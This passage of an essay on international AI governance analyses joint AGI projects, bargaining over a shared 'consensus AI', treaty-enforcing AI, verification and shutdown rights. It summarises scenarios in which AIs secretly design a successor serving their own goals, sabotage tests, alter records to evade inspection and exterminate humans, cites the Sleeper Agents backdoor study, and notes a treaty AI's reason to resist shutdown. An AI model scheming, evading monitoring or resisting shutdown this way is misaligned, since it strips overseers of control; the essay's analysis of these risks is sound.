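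Finally, one member might gain control of the project's management. The staff who train the model know far more about it than the governments that vote on it, and they could secretly train it to favour one country or themselves. The home country of the company the project hired would matter a great deal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a team that estimates risks independently of the people who manage them, and response plans for stolen weights or an internal power grab. The auditors would need to come from countries that didn't trust each other, or one side could gain control of them too.

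### Who goes first

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch asked the United Nations to create an authority that would own or control all potentially dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would have been able to punish violators, and no great power could have vetoed the punishment.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls.

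Each side had good reason to reject the order of steps the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Moscow also expected most members of the authority to side with Washington, and without a veto it could not have blocked their decisions.

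The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent, and the talks eventually failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Stalin's programme was already under way when Baruch spoke, so he might have refused a deal whatever the order of its concessions.

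A joint AI laboratory would face the same problem from the start. If the American company were eight months ahead when it merged with the Chinese one, its researchers would soon teach their Chinese colleagues most of what they know. If the laboratory then collapsed, the United States would have lost most of its lead and gained little in return.

The United States and China could exchange concessions in stages. China might admit inspectors to its data centres in return for an older American model, then place some of its chips under joint control in return for a newer one. But China could later expel the inspectors and keep what it had learned from the models. Goldstein and Salib don't propose an order for these steps. Forethought mostly avoids the problem by giving the United States a majority stake, but its project would not end the race with China unless China accepted a minority stake or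 agreed to stop.

### The case for a monopoly, and against it

Baruch's plan drew on an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which argued that international ownership would make cheating easier to detect. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to work out whether each plant had a peaceful purpose. If only an international authority could run them, any national plant would be a violation. Similarly, if only one project could carry out large training runs, inspectors would have to find any other large runs but not work out what they were for.

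*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives this idea under the name "International Monopoly" and compares it with a non-proliferation regime, in which a few great powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it and deny it to everyone else. Non-proliferation has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, and great powers like it because it preserves their advantage. But it leaves them free to race one another, so it does little to prevent accidents during development.

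Keeping the number of AI developers small may be enough to prevent a disaster if the danger declines as AI improves. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could both survive an attack and retaliate, they gained little from extra warheads, so they could agree to limits. AI could follow the same pattern if developers learn to build safe systems and have little to gain from riskier ones. But if each new advance remains both tempting and dangerous, having fewer developers only delays the disaster.

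A monopoly would leave only one developer, but its greater advantage is that it could stop development when it saw a danger, without worrying that a rival would overtake it. Without a monopoly, great powers could in principle stop together under an agreement with inspections, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. They consider it too early to tell which approach is most feasible, and note that powerful states fear that rivals will cheat or take over any body that limits them. If a monopoly collapsed, the state that ended up with its AI might dominate all the others.

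The main objection to a monopoly is that it could give whoever controlled it unprecedented power. Forethought considers a monopoly worse in this respect than well-regulated private companies, but it prefers an international project to a purely American one because each member would insist on safeguards against the others. It argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so a coalition of democracies should be safer than any single country.

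The arithmetic supports this only if the safeguards work. Suppose each of the nine founding states' leaders had an independent 10 per cent chance of wanting to seize power. The chance that at least six would want to at once is about 1 in 16,000. But if the American president could take over the data centres without the other states' consent, the chance that someone able to seize power would want to would still be at least 10 per cent. A project that protected its members from one another might also fail to protect everyone else, and only a small minority of the world's people live in the nine founding states.

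In the newsletter version of Forethought's proposal, its author is more hesitant about an international project. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If both are true, there is less need for one project that can slow everyone down, but the danger of putting so much power in one place remains.

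## One AI with an agreed objective

The governments that own a consensus AI would have to agree on its ultimate objective before switching it on. The AI would then make the decisions itself, so neither government would need to outvote the other. The members of a joint project, by contrast, can vote on each decision, so they don't have to agree on an ultimate objective in advance.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI together. If they can't agree on how it should treat each of them, they may build separate AIs and race, which would leave less time to make either AI safe. An easier way to bargain over the shared AI would make a race less likely.

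### Writing the bargain into the AI

One simple way to combine two governments' goals is to add them up. Each government gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. The AI then maximises

w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the two governments' utilities and w is the weight on the first government's.

A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 implies that, under certain conditions, a shared AI must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its owners' utilities. The conditions are that the owners and the AI all choose consistently between gambles and agree on the probabilities, and that the AI never goes against a preference that all the owners share.

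The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so the powers would bargain over them. If both powers have the logarithmic values used earlier and the AI divides resources between them, each power's share equals its weight. A weight of 0.78 would reproduce the 78 per cent share that the Nash solution gave a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning.

Weights work badly for powers that value resources linearly. If the first power has a weight of 0.51, the AI would give it everything, because each unit adds slightly more to the weighted total in that power's hands. Critch suggests adjusting the owners' utilities very slightly so that the AI can choose a division between the extremes. He also points out that an AI serving only one owner would count as efficient, so the owners still have to check that each does better than it would without an agreement.

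### Comparing two scales of value

The owners must agree on a scale for their ratings before the weights have a definite meaning. Suppose the AI must choose between a Moon base and a fusion programme. Washington rates the Moon base at 60 and the fusion programme at 30, while Beijing rates them at 20 and 40. With equal weights, the Moon base has the higher average, 40 to 35. But Beijing could double all its ratings without changing its preferences, just as one can measure the same temperatures in different units. The fusion programme would then have the higher average, 55 to 50.

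Economists have long disagreed about whether either scale could be right. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can observe whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position. That is harder to do for a state because it has no single mind.

The owners could instead set each government's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, but the result would depend on which outcomes they listed. If Beijing rated its favourite outcome twice as high as its second favourite, leaving the favourite off the list would double Beijing's ratings for everything else.

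Negotiators could also avoid comparing the two sides' utilities. The Nash solution picks the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains in utility. Doubling one side's utilities doubles this product for every possible split, so the best split stays the same. Negotiators could therefore agree on a split first and then work out which weights would make the AI choose it. The weights would reflect what each side had negotiated, without implying that either side's goals mattered more.

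Somebody would still have to decide what each state wants. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the officials and executives who oversee the leading American AI ask whether its instructions could balance everyone's interests equally. They can't decide whether "everyone" means all humans, all Americans or a compromise between their own views, and they mostly avoid the question.

The owners could instead give the AI rules. They might forbid it to attack either country or change either government, and let it do anything else that both owners approve. A rule could protect something vital to one owner, whereas a weighted sum would let the AI sacrifice it if the other owner gained enough. But the AI would still have to interpret the rules. For example, Washington and Beijing would probably disagree about whether broadcasting uncensored news into China counts as an attempt to change its government. Whatever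 the AI used to settle such questions would become part of its objective.

### Owners who expect different futures

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the owners agree on the odds, which rival governments often don't. Critch worked out how an AI with an efficient policy would act if its owners disagreed. A policy is efficient if no other policy looks better to one owner without looking worse to the other.

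An efficient AI has to use each owner's beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner. When it observes something, it also has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to that observation.

For example, suppose the weights start out equal, and the first power gives some event a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. If the event occurs, multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Scaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the event doesn't occur, the first power's weight becomes 0.2 and the second's becomes 0.8.

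Critch proves this by imagining a weighted coin toss that decides which of two worlds the AI is in. The first owner's beliefs are correct in one world and the second owner's in the other, and the AI should serve whichever owner is right. The AI can't see how the coin landed, but it can learn from events which world it is probably in and shift its efforts accordingly. The best policy in this imaginary situation is also efficient for the two real owners.

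The shift works like a bet that both owners expect to win. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. With equal fixed weights, the robot would cut the cake in half and each would get 20. Any other fixed weights would also leave at least one of them worse off than the bet.

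Two powers with logarithmic values would also want to bet. In the earlier example, each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 80 per cent of the resources and a 20 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent. To each power, that bet is worth as much as a guaranteed 61 per cent, whereas equal fixed weights would guarantee it only 50 per cent.

But the two sides can't both be right. If the cake really has a 90 per cent chance of looking red, Bob can expect only 3 from the bet. He and Alice together can expect 30, compared with 40 if they had shared the cake. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because people support the same choice for contradictory reasons.

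This is a good argument for comparing evidence before signing. Critch assumes that the owners have already done so, and that each knows what the other believes but sees no reason to change its mind. Governments with secret intelligence would not meet these assumptions. A government that kept a relevant secret could win influence over the AI from a rival that would not have made the bet if it had known the secret.

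### Whether the losing state would comply

Each further event like the one above would multiply the ratio between the weights by four. The losing power would have 1.5 per cent of the resources after three such events and 0.4 per cent after four. In the earlier model, a cautious power would accept no less than 1 per cent in place of an even race, so after four wrong forecasts it would prefer to race, if it still could.

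Smaller disagreements also add up. Suppose the powers bet on 100 separate events, and one power gives each event a 60 per cent chance while the other gives it 50 per cent. If 60 of the events occur, equal starting weights become about 0.88 for the first power and 0.12 for the second.

The losing government would have to tell its citizens that the AI now gave their interests less weight because the government had made poor forecasts. It might accuse its rival, perhaps correctly, of arranging the events, since a power that had bet heavily on a blackout in its rival's capital would gain by causing one. The owners could also lie about their beliefs or exaggerate what they would get without a deal, and Critch lists preventing such lies among the problems still to solve.

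Limiting how far the weights can shift would keep most of the benefit. If they could never move beyond 0.7 and 0.3, each side would still value the 80–20 bet in advance as much as a guaranteed 59 per cent of the resources, and the loser would get 30 per cent. Fixed weights would be even simpler and would avoid resentment over a lost bet.

None of these weights can make a government comply if it still has the means to leave. A government that had handed its weapons and data centres to the consensus AI might have no choice but to comply, so it would have good reason to be very sure about the AI first.

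### The story of Consensus-1

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a joint AI called Consensus-1. In the ending where American developers don't slow down, the United States and China have filled their arsenals with armed drones and new missiles by 2029. As a way out, the two countries' AIs propose that both governments retire them and install a shared successor whose goal is for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese counterpart design this successor and its chips together. International monitors watch as each country replaces its old chips.

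Neither AI shares its owners' goals, although people believe they have ended an arms race. Agent-5's purpose is to make the world safe for its predecessor, Agent-4, which mainly wants to do research and gain power. Consensus-1 is therefore a compromise between two AIs that didn't want to fight each other, and it serves them instead of the two countries.

At first everything seems to go well. The new AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, and people live on a generous basic income. It waits to turn against humans because its chance of success grows with its power. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans get in the way of its factories, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

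This is a story, so it can't show how likely such a betrayal is. But it does show a weak point in the plan, because the governments relied on their AIs to design the successor and then gave up the only systems that might have stopped it.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, doubts that the Chinese and American AIs would cooperate so smoothly when one was much more powerful and they had so much to negotiate. It also suggests that an AI might hold off on building its replacement unless it was confident that the replacement would share its goals.

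*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario that its author developed with Kokotajlo's team, also ends with a Consensus-1. The author tried other endings that didn't work and was surprised to arrive at one so similar. But he had taken the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the second scenario adds little evidence that events would turn out this way.

### An AI that only enforces a treaty

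In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 has the smaller job of enforcing a treaty, which takes priority over any later order or attempt to retrain the system. The published treaty gives both governments nearly everything they want. Consensus-1 also secretly enforces a deal over space between the American and Chinese AIs. The American AI tells the White House about both agreements, but the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the public one.

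An AI that honestly enforced a treaty would be much easier to specify than one that pursued everyone's goals. The governments would only have to agree on what counted as a breach and how the AI should respond, without comparing utilities or choosing a vision of the future. But the AI would still need to be strong enough to stop a great power that broke the treaty.

*AI 2027* describes how the shared AI could get that power through chips that run only that AI, which both countries would install at the same pace. Suppose each country begins with 100 units of computing power, and one breaks the deal when 30 per cent of its chips are new. It would have 70 units against 130, because the 30 treaty-bound units in its own infrastructure would side with its rival's 100. If it waited until half its chips were new, it would have 50 against 150. Secret data centres would also be risky, because the country's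 own infrastructure would help to find them.

A country that starts out stronger would remain able to break the deal for longer. If it had 175 units and its rival had 100, it would outmatch all its opponents until about 21 per cent of its chips were new. With a ten-to-one lead, it would outmatch them until 45 per cent were new. The weaker country might therefore insist that the leader replace many of its chips first.

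The replacement could also take a dangerously long time. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, it takes almost a year to make enough of the new chips. For the first few months, the governments shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The economy suffers badly, and the treaty could collapse at any moment. Once devices on the servers let auditors check that nobody is training AI on those servers, the governments restore the connections and then gradually bring the other data centres back online.

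Another approach is to give the AI its own armed force. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the United States and China could jointly build an impartial military controlled by AI systems. In the past, any world police force strong enough to be effective would have been a tempting target for takeover. The essay argues that AI controllers could be harder to capture, since both countries would help design them and could protect them against tampering.

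Such a force might not have to be stronger than the powers it polices. If two powers each have 100 units of military strength and the enforcer has 20, it can join the victim of an attack and outweigh the attacker by 120 to 100, but it couldn't conquer either power on its own. If the powers have 175 and 100 units, the enforcer needs more than 75 to help the weaker power outweigh the stronger one, but fewer than 100 to remain weaker than both.

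Once one power is more than twice as strong as the other, an enforcer must be stronger than the weaker power to protect it. Real military strength doesn't add up so neatly, but a modest enforcer would work best between near equals. Even then, both sides would have reason to capture it, since its 20 units would give either one the advantage.

### How each side could check the design

The two governments could agree on the AI's code and training data, train it separately and compare the results. If they got identical models, neither could have secretly substituted its own version. They would need very similar hardware, because small rounding differences between chips can change the result. An exact match would show only that both had followed the agreed procedure, which might still produce an AI with the wrong goals.

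They could also test how the AI behaved. If it had a hidden flaw that showed up in one situation out of a million, a hundred thousand random tests would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding it, and three million would have about a 95 per cent chance. But if the AI could tell when it was being tested, it might pass every time. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour.

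In *AI 2027*, the two governments can't agree on a test for misalignment that both trust. The Americans offer to prove that China's AI is misaligned if they can examine it, but Beijing suspects a trick. The Americans then provide tests for the Chinese to run themselves. The AI passes, and the Americans say it may have sabotaged the tests, since it runs security in China's data centres. Lie detectors don't help, because neither government would trust one that the other's AI had built.

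An inspection can fail even inside one country. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the United States has two American AIs examine each other for a week. One correctly concludes that the other is working against humans, but the guilty AI has already altered its records and casts suspicion on its accuser. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, though the evidence is enough for the President to shut down the guilty AI.

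Later in the same scenario, many world leaders accept Consensus-1 without understanding its full purpose. They think the treaty is narrower than it is, and war seems to be their main alternative. Even the AIs that designed Consensus-1 aren't entirely sure it has the goals they intended.

### Whether one AI or two would be safer

Suppose each AI has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. With only one AI, the risk of failure is 10 per cent. With two AIs whose faults are independent, the risk depends on whether one can stop the other. If either could cause a disaster alone, the risk is the chance that at least one is misaligned, which is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. If a sound AI could always stop a faulty one, the risk is the chance that both are misaligned, which is 0.1² = 1 per cent.

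The true risk would depend on how often a sound AI stopped a faulty one. If it did so with probability c, the risk would be 0.01 + 0.18(1 − c), which equals 10 per cent when c is one half. Two AIs are safer than one if c is more than one half, whatever each AI's chance of being misaligned, provided that chance is the same for all of them.

A rival might have little chance of stopping a misaligned AI that could release an incurable disease in secret, but would have a much better chance if the AI had to build an army first.

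The table shows how shared flaws would change the risk. In the middle row, there is a 5 per cent chance that a common flaw makes both AIs misaligned, and independent faults raise each AI's total chance of misalignment to 10 per cent.

| Source of the faults | At least one AI is misaligned | Both are misaligned | Risk if a sound AI stops a faulty one 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 19% | 1% | 4.6% |
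| About half shared | 14.7% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| All shared | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The two countries' AIs are likely to share flaws, because developers in both countries train on much of the same internet text, use many of the same published methods, and may copy one another's models. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China steals an American model and builds on it. If developers in both countries make the same mistake in training, their AIs could end up with the same bad goals, and neither country might notice if their tests share a flaw too.

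Engineers found a similar problem in ordinary software. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

A single AI might also be safer than either of the two it replaced. Without a race, the governments could pool their researchers and take more time. In the table's first row, the joint AI would be the safer choice if the governments could reduce its risk below 4.6 per cent.

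The risk would rise again if the two countries' existing AIs designed the new AI. Assuming independent faults, the chance of failure would be 19 per cent if either designer could corrupt the new AI when misaligned. It would fall to 1 per cent if an aligned designer could always catch the other's sabotage. Having each check the other's work doesn't help when both are misaligned, as they are in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

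### Changing the terms and switching it off

If either owner could retrain a consensus AI, its promises would be no more reliable than that owner's, but if nobody could, any mistake in its objective might last forever. Kokotajlo's team doesn't recommend building Consensus-1. Its Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach, and Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the plan, describe it as an effort to keep the whole transition reversible.

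One compromise is to let the owners change the objective only if both agree. They could then fix mistakes that hurt both of them, but an owner that benefited from a mistake could refuse to correct it.

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to approve any amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island used this rule to block a national import duty, leaving the government short of money. The framers of the present Constitution got around the rule in 1787 by declaring that approval from nine of the thirteen states would be enough to adopt it. An AI that enforced the original rule would have stopped them.

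The AI would also need a way to decide who could consent for a state, including whether generals who had just overthrown the government could approve a new objective. A persuasive AI might talk both governments into an amendment that gave it more power.

Shutdown rights pose a similar choice. Suppose each government has a 70 per cent chance of noticing a serious fault and a 2 per cent chance per year of wanting to shut down the AI for selfish reasons. The table assumes that the two governments' decisions are independent and that the AI doesn't resist.

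| Who can shut the AI down | Chance that a serious fault leads to shutdown | Chance of a selfish shutdown within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Either government | 91% | 55% |
| Only both together | 49% | 1% |

The governments might let either one pause the AI for a month but require both to agree to a permanent shutdown. A pause would give them time to investigate a fault. It would also give a cheating government a month without enforcement by the AI, so inspectors would have to take over enforcement during the pause. The governments would need to agree beforehand on what would replace the AI after a permanent shutdown, or the shutdown could start a new race.

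An AI designed to enforce a treaty would have a reason to resist being shut down, since it couldn't enforce anything while switched off. Its designers would have to make it accept a shutdown that followed the agreed procedure but resist every other attempt. Nobody has shown how to do this reliably for an AI much more intelligent than its designers.

### Bostrom's case for a single decision-maker

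The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order in which one agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI, and it might leave most decisions to others. A consensus AI would be a singleton if neither great power could overrule it, and so would a treaty-enforcing AI strong enough to defeat everyone else.

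Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that continue because nobody has authority over everyone. It could prevent wars and arms races, and stop people from using a technology that would let a small group destroy civilisation. An agreement among all other countries won't prevent a disaster that one uncooperative country can cause alone.

He also worries about competition over very long periods. Suppose one society gives up art, leisure and everything else that makes life worthwhile to grow 1 percentage point faster each year than its neighbours. After a thousand years, it will have grown about 20,000 times as much as they have. The neighbours could make the same sacrifices or become insignificant, unless some higher authority stopped the competition.

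Bostrom doesn't claim that every singleton would be good. Many tyrannies have ended because they lost wars or fell behind their neighbours, but a singleton with bad values would face neither danger, and its people would have no free country to flee to. Even a well-meaning singleton would reduce the moral diversity that separate societies could preserve.

Countries can also solve some problems without a common ruler. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But substitutes were available, and no country could have conquered the others by secretly making more of the chemicals. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

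The case for a singleton is therefore strongest where one violation could be disastrous and ordinary treaties might fail. A treaty-enforcing AI could focus on those dangers and leave the powers to pursue their own values elsewhere. If it were weaker than each power, they could resist it when it went beyond its mandate, but it could not stop them if they both broke the treaty.
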